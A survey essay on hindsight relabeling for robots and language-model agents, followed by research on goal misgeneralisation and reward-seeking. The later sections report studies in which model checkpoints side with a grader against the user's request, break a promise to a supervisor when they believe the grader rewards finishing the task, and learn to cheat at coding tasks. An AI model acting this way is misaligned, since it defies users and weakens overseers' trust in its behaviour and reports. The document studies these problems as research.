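Some objectives concern the overall pattern of behaviour. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. No Markov reward makes that the only optimal policy, because whenever a mixture of actions is optimal, each action in it is also optimal on its own. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the forward-backward method to objectives of this kind, which aren't simple sums of rewards.

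*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but argues that it does not cover how open-ended processes like evolution pursue goals.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, also accept the theorem but question whether people's purposes always satisfy its axioms. Their main example is the requirement to rank every pair of outcomes, since some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. The same difficulty can arise with a household robot, whose owner may care about both tidiness and privacy without having a view on how much of one to give up for the other. The robot's reward function has to fix that trade-off anyway.

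## Does the method carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent receives its goal as a sentence and pursues it by clicking through web pages, calling software tools or typing commands. HER's map m(s) gives a box's final position, but no such formula converts a web-browsing session into a request that the session fulfilled. Another model has to write the request from the record of the run, and it can get the request wrong.

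A few language tasks still have a simple map. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies relabeling to arithmetic problems with a target number. Suppose a model has to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, and writes 3 × 9 − 5 = 22. Relabeling changes the target in the prompt to 22, which makes the failed attempt a correct solution. This works because the target was arbitrary. If a model answers 41 to "What is 17 × 3?", changing the expected answer to 41 would teach it false arithmetic.

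### One flight, several labels

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday. The site lists three flights, and the agent books flight C.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | 1 | 5 h 10 min |
| B | $180 | 0 | 2 h 55 min |
| C | $260 | 0 | 2 h 40 min |

A describing model could give this run several labels:

| Label | True of the run? | What it would teach the agent |
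|---|---|---|
| Book the cheapest nonstop flight | No, B costs less | To pick C over B for a user who wants to save money |
| Book the fastest flight | Yes | To pick the shortest flight |
| Book the most expensive flight | Yes | To pick the highest price |
| Book a flight to Chicago on Friday | Yes | That a $260 ticket is fine if the user states no preference |

A checker can easily miss the false label, because catching it requires comparing C with flights the agent didn't book. C is both the fastest flight and the most expensive, so both of those labels are true, and nothing in the run determines which request it should illustrate. The describing model has to choose, presumably based on what people usually ask for.

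Even "book the fastest flight" may teach the agent less than it seems to. If C was at the top of the page, an agent that always books the first result would get the same credit. If C was the fastest only by chance, the label has the same bias towards lucky outcomes as relabeling in robotics.

### How AgentHER relabels a failed run

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies the idea to runs that developers usually throw away. The procedure has five steps:

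1. A program classifies the failure, for example as an incomplete task or a violated constraint. It discards runs that left nothing useful behind and runs with serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. It lists what the agent actually achieved and found out, using only facts that appear in the record.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turns this summary into a new request. The request has to sound like a real user, match the original in complexity and contain nothing that the run failed to satisfy.
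4. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer, reads the run and the new request and judges whether one fully satisfies the other. Both models have to give a confidence of at least 0.5. If they don't, GPT-4o-mini gets up to two more tries.
5. The program stores the run as a good response to the new request. It also stores a preference pair, which marks the run as better suited to the new request than to the original.

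If no request passes both models in step 4, the published algorithm can still keep one that GPT-4o-mini rated at 0.4 or higher, without requiring it to pass Qwen's check.

Ding tested the method on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, and on ToolBench, where they call online services. The failed runs came from an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with 3,000 for WebArena and 5,000 for ToolBench. About three quarters of these runs received an accepted label. Ding then fine-tuned four models and tested them on tasks they hadn't trained on. The table gives their success rates in percent.

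| Model | WebArena, untrained | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, AgentHER | ToolBench, untrained | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 22.3 | 29.9 | 53.2 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.9 | 29.9 | 37.7 | 60.1 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 17.8 | 26.5 | 44.6 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 69.0 |

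Training on relabeled failures as well as successful runs raised the models' scores by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successful runs alone. Labeling the 3,000 WebArena runs cost about $3.

Three annotators then judged a sample of the accepted labels and found 2.9% invalid on WebArena (4 of 137) and 4% on ToolBench. When GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, 5.9% of the sampled WebArena labels were invalid (10 of 169). These samples are too small to show that the second judge made the difference. The confidence threshold had a clearer effect. Without it, 15% of the labels were bad and the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 26.5% to 22.3%.

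The true error rate may be higher, because one of the paper's two worked examples looks mislabeled. The user had asked for a list of a software project's open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, narrowed them to the 8 with recent updates, and answered that there were 8 open issues and none was stale. Those numbers imply that it missed three stale issues. The new request was for a list of all the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it with high confidence, apparently because all 11 issues had appeared on the agent's screen. But the agent's answer gave only a count of 8 and didn't list any issues.

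### Every achievement in a run

An agent can also achieve things that nobody asked for on its way to success. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects all of them. Its main test is ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. In one example, the agent was supposed to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it put a mug in the fridge instead. A large model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads each run and lists every goal the agent achieved, choosing from six templates such as "put a clean [object] in [receptacle]". The agent, a much smaller model with about a billion parameters, then trains on these labeled runs along with ordinary demonstrations.

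To keep the agent from copying detours, the large model marks which actions the new goal needed, and training skips the rest. The program also favours long, efficient examples by giving each one the weight

(n/T)^0.8 · n,

where T is the number of actions and n is the number that the goal needed. An example with 10 useful actions out of 10 gets a weight of 10. With 10 useful actions out of 40 the weight falls to 3.3, and a trivial task that takes two actions gets only 2.

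Relabeling raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 76% to 96%, averaged over three runs. It helped less on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100. Li and colleagues expected the smaller gain because a WebShop episode ends with a single purchase and so contains only one goal.

Skipping the useless actions was essential when demonstrations were scarce. With 800 demonstrations, success in unfamiliar rooms was 55% without relabeling, 84% with the full method and only 58% when the agent copied every action. A version closer to classic HER, which relabeled only failed runs and only with the last goal achieved, reached 68%. With the full set of more than 3,200 demonstrations, this version scored 70%, below the 78% without relabeling.

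The team checked 200 labels by hand and found 180 correct. One wrong label was "put a cool tomato in fridge", when the agent had used the fridge to cool the tomato but never put it there. A 10% error rate is high, but the large model was far better at describing tasks than at doing them. When it acted as the agent, it succeeded in only 21% of the unfamiliar rooms.

The labels also skew towards tasks that are easy to complete by accident. The most common was putting an object somewhere. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the labels, and an agent trained with 800 demonstrations completed that task only 55% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the method uses exploration well but doesn't provide enough variety by itself.

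### Labels from a robot's own video

AgentHER works on a fixed collection of old runs, whereas Xu and colleagues' method, which raised a robot arm's success from 0% to 56%, relabels failures while the robot is still learning. The describing model receives only video frames and a list of the objects in the scene, and each attempt is then scored 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. Removing the object list, the "unclear" score or the option to report that nothing happened slowed learning.

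Because the robot chose its actions under the old instruction, the exact correction, used in the hindsight policy gradients of Rauber and colleagues, multiplies the probability ratios for every step so far. A typical ratio was 0.94, and multiplying 0.94 by itself 400 times gives less than one in ten billion, so most attempts would count for almost nothing. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps learning stable.

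They report no error rate for their labels and acknowledge that the describing model sometimes generates false details. In one published example, the label describes the robot pouring the contents of a wine bottle into a bowl. The result on the physical arm comes from a single training run per method.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, accept that some labels will be wrong. Their model writes directions for the route a simulated robot actually took, and an image-matching program scores how well those directions, especially the landmarks in them, fit what the robot saw. Directions that fit poorly get less weight in training. The score should catch an invented staircase, but it would probably rarely catch "left" written in place of "right".

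### Hindsight for recipes and for credit

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, use relabeling to write a library of recipes for an agent to consult, without changing the agent's weights. A model invents a task that a failed run would have solved, and the agent then attempts the new task. About half of the failures become successes this way. The system extracts a warning for the library from a run marked as a failure, but a recipe from the same behaviour marked as a success.

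*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses hindsight to assign credit to actions without changing the goal. After a run, the program shows the model the final outcome and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. If an action's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratio is 2, and the action gets more credit than one whose probability stayed the same. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method reached 96% on ALFWorld, compared with 78% for GRPO. A failed run still gets a reward of zero and is never relabeled as a success at something else, so the dispute over invented requests doesn't apply to this method.

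### Does relabeling make an agent more obedient?

In principle it should, because booking flight C earns credit under "fastest" and none under "cheapest".

The methods differ in how much of this contrast they actually provide. Li and colleagues train on relabeled runs as plain demonstrations, so the agent learns that C suits "fastest" but gets no signal that C was wrong for "cheapest". Xu and colleagues keep the original task and its reward of 0 alongside the new one. Ding's preference pairs make the contrast explicit. If π is the current model and π₀ a frozen copy from before training, they push up

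log [π(run | new request) / π₀(run | new request)] − log [π(run | old request) / π₀(run | old request)].

The model can raise this number by making the run more likely after the new request, less likely after the old one, or both. Without the pairs, Qwen2.5-7B's success fell by 2.5 points.

The pairs can also teach an agent the wrong contrast. Ding's other worked example began with a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu and late Sunday hours. No restaurant qualified, so the run counted as a failure and was given a new request, for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. If an agent correctly answers that nothing matches, a pair like this trains it away from that answer.

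The best evidence that relabeling helps an agent follow instructions comes from Xu and colleagues. Before training, their physical robot often grabbed a roll of tape whatever it was told to do. Relabeling paired those attempts with instructions about tape, and the robot got better at picking up the green container when told to. In the simulated microwave task, the robot at first kept going for a mug when told to close the door. By the end of training, it never did so and succeeded 94% of the time. When the team shuffled the new instructions among the groups of attempts and left everything else the same, success fell to 0%, which shows that the instructions had to match the behaviour.

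In Ding's experiments, the match between run and request mattered less. Pairing the runs with random requests lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 26.5% to 20.4%, still above the 17.8% it reached with successful runs alone. Part of AgentHER's gain may therefore come from seeing more examples of how websites work, whatever request is attached to them.

Another robot experiment counts against the claim. In *CAST* (2025), a policy trained with hindsight labels alone moved around competently but largely ignored language. It could follow "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions produces much the same path, but it struggled when told to go to a particular object. Adding counterfactual labels, which are other instructions the robot could have followed in the same scene, improved this considerably and doubled the success rate in object-handling tests with distractors. *When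 Vision Overrides Language* (2026) similarly finds that other robot policies often repeat a familiar behaviour for a scene when instructed to do something else.

These results are compatible. If each scene in the training data comes with one behaviour and one label, the agent can predict the action from the picture alone and need not learn to use the label. Xu and colleagues train on several attempts in the same scene, under at least two instructions, with different rewards. Relabeling probably improves how well the agent follows instructions only when the data contain that kind of contrast within a scene.

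None of these language-agent experiments tests obedience directly by changing one word of a request, such as "cheapest" to "fastest", and checking whether the agent's choice changes. Ding and Li and colleagues measure success on benchmark tasks. An agent could improve on those by getting better at using websites, without paying closer attention to what the user asked for.

### Requests that nobody would make

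A label can be true and still not be worth learning. "Book the most expensive flight" fits the run in the example, but hardly anyone would ask for it. Training on many such labels would waste practice on useless requests. It could also affect how the agent handles vague requests such as "book me a flight", if it learned that a needlessly expensive ticket is a normal result.

Ding instructs the describing model to write natural, plausible requests, but the annotators judged only whether the run satisfied the request, not whether a user would ever make it. The new requests covered 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for the successful runs. This shows that the labels broaden the training data, but not that they match what users want.

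Li and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because their six templates describe sensible chores. They point out that this won't work in open-ended settings, where an accidental achievement may have little value to the user or even be malicious. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong folder, relabeling turns the mistake into a successful demonstration of deleting that folder. They suggest comparing each new goal with the user's original request and filtering out harmful goals, but they haven't tested either safeguard. When a model's judgement sets the reward, the agent may also learn to produce whatever that model rates highly, whether or not it achieves the goal.

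### Use in frontier training

The leading AI companies have not disclosed whether they use hindsight relabeling to train their strongest models. According to *AgentBrew* (2026), developers usually produce training data for tool-using agents by defining tasks first, having strong models attempt them, and keeping only the successful runs. The paper lists hindsight relabeling among the alternatives.

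The published experiments use small or older models, so they don't show how much a frontier model would gain. A stronger agent leaves fewer failures to relabel. In Chakrabarti and Indurthi's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol at its high setting completed 86% of ALFWorld tasks, against 48% for GPT-4o. Ding saw returns shrink even with a small model. The first round of relabeling raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 8.7 points, while the next two rounds, which relabeled the improved model's own failures, added 1.4 and 0.3. Harder tasks would supply new failures, but the describing model would have to follow longer, more complicated runs. Li and colleagues expect that it may need its own training.

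## Does the commanded goal stay in control?

An agent that can carry out a command may still use its skill for something else. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in an unfamiliar situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the standard example, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and credit it to Langosco and colleagues (2022) and Shah and colleagues (2022).

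That agent had one task and took no goal as input, so a user could not tell it to go for the coin rather than the right-hand wall. Later experiments show more about how such unintended goals form, and some of them used agents that do take instructions.

### Maze agents with preferences of their own

Brown and Young's agents also took no goal as input. Each saw only a picture of an 8 × 8 maze containing one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each move that didn't reach it brought a penalty of 0.1. The maze changed every episode.

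The goal objects came in three colours and four shapes, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for a second stage, with a different red or black object as the new goal. That gave 96 agents with two stages of training and 108 agents altogether.

For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The agents had never seen two objects at once, so their training reward hadn't specified what to do when there were two.

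The agents could have behaved erratically, but mostly they didn't. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A)).

A gap of 0 between two objects' scores means a 50% chance of choosing either one, a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scored one, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. No set of scores could have done this for agents with circular preferences, such as preferring crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The 89.73% figure covers only the direction of a preference, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one.

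Shape influenced the choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross tended to go for other crosses rather than other red things, which matches earlier findings on this type of image-processing network.

Agents also still valued the features of their first goal after 3 million steps of training on a second, even when the second goal didn't share those features. If the two goals had a feature in common, agents came to value it more strongly and put less value on whatever was new about the second goal. Swapping the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with noticeably different preferences.

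Brown and Young trained 108 agents with many different training histories, but they trained each agent only once and used the same algorithm and network design for all of them.

### Forecasting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young also wanted to predict an agent's preferences without watching it choose. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features. The method simulates training by raising the numbers for the goal's features until the goal is valuable enough. A second stage starts with the numbers from the end of the first.

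In the simplest case, where the network learns all features equally fast and never confuses them, a completed stage of training changes the numbers w to

w + φ · (T − v) / k.

Here φ marks the features the goal has, k is how many of them there are, v is the goal's current value and T is the value at which training stops. If T is 4 and every number starts at 0, training on a red cross gives red and cross 2 each. A black cross is then already worth 2 because of its shape, so training on it next adds only 1 to black and 1 to cross.

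| | After red cross | After red cross, then black cross | After black cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Value of a red cross | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Value of a black cross | 2 | 4 | 4 |

This toy calculation reproduces all three effects. Red keeps its value through the second stage, cross gains value, and black ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The agent would choose the red cross over the black one 73% of the time, although only the black one was rewarded in the second stage.

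The full method also includes a grid of numbers for how fast the network learns each feature and how often it confuses one with another. Brown and Young fitted 57 such settings once and used them for 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Settings fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than any rival model did. A rival that used only the latest stage did clearly worse. One that used both stages but left out their order came close to the full method, so the order of training has a real but fairly small effect.

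These results are evidence against the idea that the latest reward simply overwrites earlier goals. They are weaker evidence about commands, because retraining on a new reward changes the agent's weights, while changing the command leaves them as they are and relies on the agent having learned to respond to its input.

### How a motive can spread

A liking for crosses affects an agent's behaviour only where there are crosses. AI safety researchers worry more about a motive that could affect behaviour anywhere, such as a model's interest in its own reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader (whatever scores its work) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

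A trait can spread in training even if the grader never checks for it. Imagine that half of a model's answers are polite, and that 60% of the polite answers are correct compared with 40% of the rest. If training copies every correct answer equally often, 60% of the copied answers are polite. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the same increase:

change in share = covariance of trait and success / average success = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.10.

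*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but the trait still became more common when it was correlated with high quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality. It couldn't spread if no action displayed it initially. The researchers also set out to test how accurately the equation tracks traits in small language models during reinforcement learning.

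*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks when reward-seeking in particular should spread. Its toy model splits a model's attempts into two kinds. In a share p of them, the model reasons about what will earn reward, and scores R on average. In the rest it relies on habits suited to the task at hand, and scores L. The average reward is

p · R + (1 − p) · L.

The post calls L the local skill. If p is 0.01, R is 0.6 and L is 0.3, the average is 0.303. Raising p would raise the average, so training pushes p up. But 99 attempts in 100 use the local skill, so that skill gets nearly all the practice. If L catches up with R before p has grown much, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

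More varied training can change the outcome of this race. In the toy model, learning in one environment carries over in part to the others. If N environments are all alike and a fraction c carries over from each to every other, a habit or skill grows 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast as it would in one environment. Let c be 0.1 for the habit of reasoning about reward and 0 for local skills, since knowing how to fix one program may not help with another. With 101 environments, the habit then grows 11 times as fast, while local skills grow no faster than before.

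In the post's simulations, a habit that was rarer at the start needed more environments before it took over. Each tenfold drop in its starting share multiplied the required number of environments by roughly the same factor.

All of this rests on strong assumptions, and the post is open about most of them:

- An attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and a single number describes how likely that is in each environment.
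- Both approaches could eventually earn a perfect score.
- Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. The post describes this as probably unrealistic.
- Carry-over from different environments simply adds up, and the model trains on all of the environments in parallel.
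- Reward-seeking starts with an average advantage in skill, and it carries over at least as well as the local skills do.
- Long reasoning has no cost.

The last two matter a lot. One reader objects that the model leaves out the resources needed to maintain a skill, which should count against reward-seeking if it has to rely on local skills anyway. Another points out that narrower motives may make the best strategy for a task easier to notice and learn.

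A third objection is that the equations don't depend on the content of the habit. A reader notes that arithmetic also carries over between environments, though it has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The habit of working out what the user asked for and doing it also carries over, and it would benefit from variety in the same way. For reward-seeking to beat that habit, thinking about the grader has to earn more reward than following the request, which requires tasks where the two lead to different behavior.

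Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* also uses a toy model and focuses on the starting point. It describes a rich-get-richer effect, which suggests that developers could influence the outcome by making a good motive common before reinforcement learning begins.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this kind of reasoning more formal. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The goal is to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause. The team tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. Agreement between the equations and measured traits shows that the framework accounts for these pressures correctly, but it doesn't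 show that a given training run will produce a reward-seeker.

### The grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking in language models, which receive their goal as a written request. The models were checkpoints (saved versions) from a run in which OpenAI trained an o3-series model to be more capable. The run included no safety training.

In one example, a late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number. A block of stray data next to the request appeared to describe a grader that rewards even numbers. The model understood the request but reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4.

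One transcript is weak evidence of how common this is, and a capable model may suspect that a statement in its prompt is part of a test. The team therefore trained the model to believe the information instead, by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treat a made-up fact as true. One such fact was that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python.

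A model that then writes more comprehensions might be trying to please the grader. It might also have inferred that users like them, or simply have comprehensions on its mind. To separate these explanations, the team trained two copies of each checkpoint. The first read that the grader wants comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops, and the second read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

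grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second).

A model that always sides with the grader scores 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with the leadership scores −100. A model that writes comprehensions 70% of the time regardless of what it has read scores 0, so ordinary habits cancel out.

The team ran such comparisons for three coding-style choices and every pairing of the grader, the user, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more likely to obey whichever authority the documents described.

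*Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a longer account by the team, gives figures for an honesty test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
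| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader valued honesty, and by far the less honest when it believed the opposite. An evaluation that happened to test only the first case would have made it look like the better model.

In the style tests, the user asked for a program and didn't mention loops, so either style satisfied the request. Those tests show whose preference a model follows when the command leaves something open. The promise test is closer to a real conflict because the model had made an explicit commitment. The odd-number example is the only one of these where the model openly defied the command.

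The team checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat at coding tasks, since cheating should make a model favour its grader more. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which according to Redwood had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The team also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to flatter. The effect was least clear in the version trained to flatter the user, probably because gpt-oss-120b leans towards the grader to begin with.

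The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect didn't appear. This course project used a different model and training run, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that this type of reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking by itself.

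Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to earn its approval. In Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, as quoted by a reader under the longer account, suppressing this awareness mostly changed the model's style and presentation, with no egregious increase in bad behaviour.

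Even a large grader gap doesn't show which motive a model has. The model might want reward for its own sake or to protect some other aim from further training, and the team's definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they pose different risks.

### What relabeling adds

None of these experiments varied hindsight relabeling, so applying them to relabeled agents takes an argument about what the training data reward.

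If Brown and Young's mazes each held two objects and a command named one of them, an agent that walked to the red cross when told to find the black diamond would store a failure for "black diamond" and, after relabeling, a success for "red cross". Always going to the red cross would then succeed at most half the time, whereas it succeeded every time in the original experiment.

But the agent may still misread the command. The table compares how often four rules lead the agent to the named object. It assumes that the command names each of the maze's two objects equally often, and that the agent picks one at random when a rule doesn't distinguish them. In the first column, every maze contains a red cross and a black diamond. In the second, the mazes use all six pairs that can be made from red and black crosses and diamonds.

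| Rule | One pair (%) | All six pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the command | 50 | 50 |
| Match the colour named | 100 | 83 |
| Match the shape named | 100 | 83 |
| Match both | 100 | 100 |

In both columns, practice penalises an agent for ignoring its command, but it penalises a misreading only in the second, where some pairs share a colour or a shape. With the narrower practice, the network's biases would determine which rule the agent learns. Brown and Young's agents learned shapes more readily than colours, so an agent with a similar network might well learn "match the shape" and later accept a red cross when the command is "black cross". Relabeling wouldn't fix this, because every relabeled trip to a red cross has "red cross" as its goal, which fits all three rules that use the command.

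How strongly training pushes an agent to use the commanded goal also depends on how varied its recorded behaviour was. If an agent learns by copying its relabeled runs, the goal can add at most H(A|S) bits of information about the recorded action, which is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If a robot turned left and right equally often at a junction, this limit is 1 bit. If it turned right 90% of the time, the limit is 0.47 bits, and if it always turned right, the limit is zero. In that last case, a robot trained to copy the runs can ignore its goal without predicting the actions less accurately, as the robots in the *CAST* experiments largely did with language.

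Brown and Young's results suggest this could be hard to undo. In their mazes, a feature the agent already valued interfered with learning a new one. A policy that has learned to act on the scene alone might likewise be slow to start using the command, even when trained on more varied data. HER is better protected than pure copying because it keeps the original attempts, in which turning right gets a reward of −1 if the goal was on the left.

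### The measure that relabeling can't contradict

Relabeling weakens a fixed preference for one outcome because it rewards different outcomes under different goals, but it can't weaken the influence of the success measure in the same way. The program chooses each new goal so that the state the agent reached counts as a success under the measure. Relabeled copies therefore never include a case where the measure is satisfied and the stored goal isn't. If the measure differs from what users mean by a goal, relabeling repeats the error each time.

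Suppose a robot that pushes a puck receives its goals as photographs, and its users care where the puck ends up. The robot's arm normally finishes next to the puck, so a relabeled photograph of a successful push could mean "bring the puck here" or "bring the arm here". If the measure of success checks only the puck's position, as in HER's own pushing task, a robot that follows the second reading arrives without the puck, receives −1 and can learn from the mistake. If the measure compares whole images, the robot can score well by matching only the arm's position, like the mug-moving arm described earlier. A robot that only copies relabeled runs never tries the second reading during training, so it gets no feedback on it.

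This sort of error isn't reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* excludes from its definition agents that exploit a flaw in their score without any notion of a grader, such as one that drove a racing boat in circles to hit targets for points and never finished the race. The arm trained with HER that pressed its box into the table is another such agent.

Language-model agents can represent a grader, so the toy model in *Physics of RL* may apply to them more directly. In that model, reward-seeking spreads if thinking about the judge earns more reward than following the request. If the judge is accurate, thinking about it earns nothing extra, because carrying out the request already earns full reward. When a second model writes and checks the labels, some are wrong, and each systematic error lets the agent earn slightly more reward by learning what the judge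 accepts. Relabeling also makes the requests more varied. By the toy model's logic, this strengthens whichever habit carries over from one request to another, whether that is reading requests carefully or pleasing the judge. More accurate labels would favour careful reading.

### Vague, empty and impossible commands

A clear command leaves little room for the practice goals to show. They could matter much more when the command is unclear.

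Relabeling can skew the practice goals. Suppose users name the near and far halves of a table equally often, but the box ends up in the near half in 90% of episodes. If each original step is stored with four relabeled copies, only (0.5 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 18% of the stored goals lie in the far half.

Now the user supplies a blurred photograph that is three times as likely to show the far half as the near half. An agent that combines the photograph with its practice goals works out the odds as

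(0.18 / 0.82) × 3 ≈ 0.66,

which is about a 40% chance that the user meant the far half. Its best bet is to push the box to the near half. If it had practised both halves equally, the same photograph would have made the far half 75% likely and the agent would have gone there. No motive of the agent's own is involved in this. It is making a sensible guess about what people want, based on a sample that its own clumsiness produced.

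The calculation assumes that training included blurred goals, which gave the agent a reason to learn the odds. If every training goal was sharp, the reward never determined how the agent should respond to a blurred one, so the agent might do almost anything when given one.

An agent may treat an empty command as a real goal. If goals are coordinates, a program that sends zeros when it has no goal is specifying a particular point on the table. In RIG, practice goals are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so a latent of all zeros probably represents a fairly typical scene. Either agent could pursue the goal it was sent and appear to be acting on a preference of its own, when it is following a command that nobody meant to give. Designers can avoid this by adding a separate signal for "no goal" and training the agent to do nothing when it receives that signal.

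Researchers have tested some commands that match no reachable state, though during training rather than after it. In the single-goal experiments, one agent got stuck on the way to an impossible goal, while another explored every room when its goal was a random vector. The detours through a patch of floor that had the goal's vector are more informative. A resemblance to the goal inside its own network attracted that agent, and the researchers could change that resemblance without changing the command.

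Over a long task, an agent may gradually depart from its original objective, even if the command was clear at the start. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues call this tendency goal drift and warn that it can be hard to notice. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy receives its goal again at every step, which should keep it from forgetting, but a language-model agent usually receives its request once, at the start of a record that grows with every page it opens and every action it takes.
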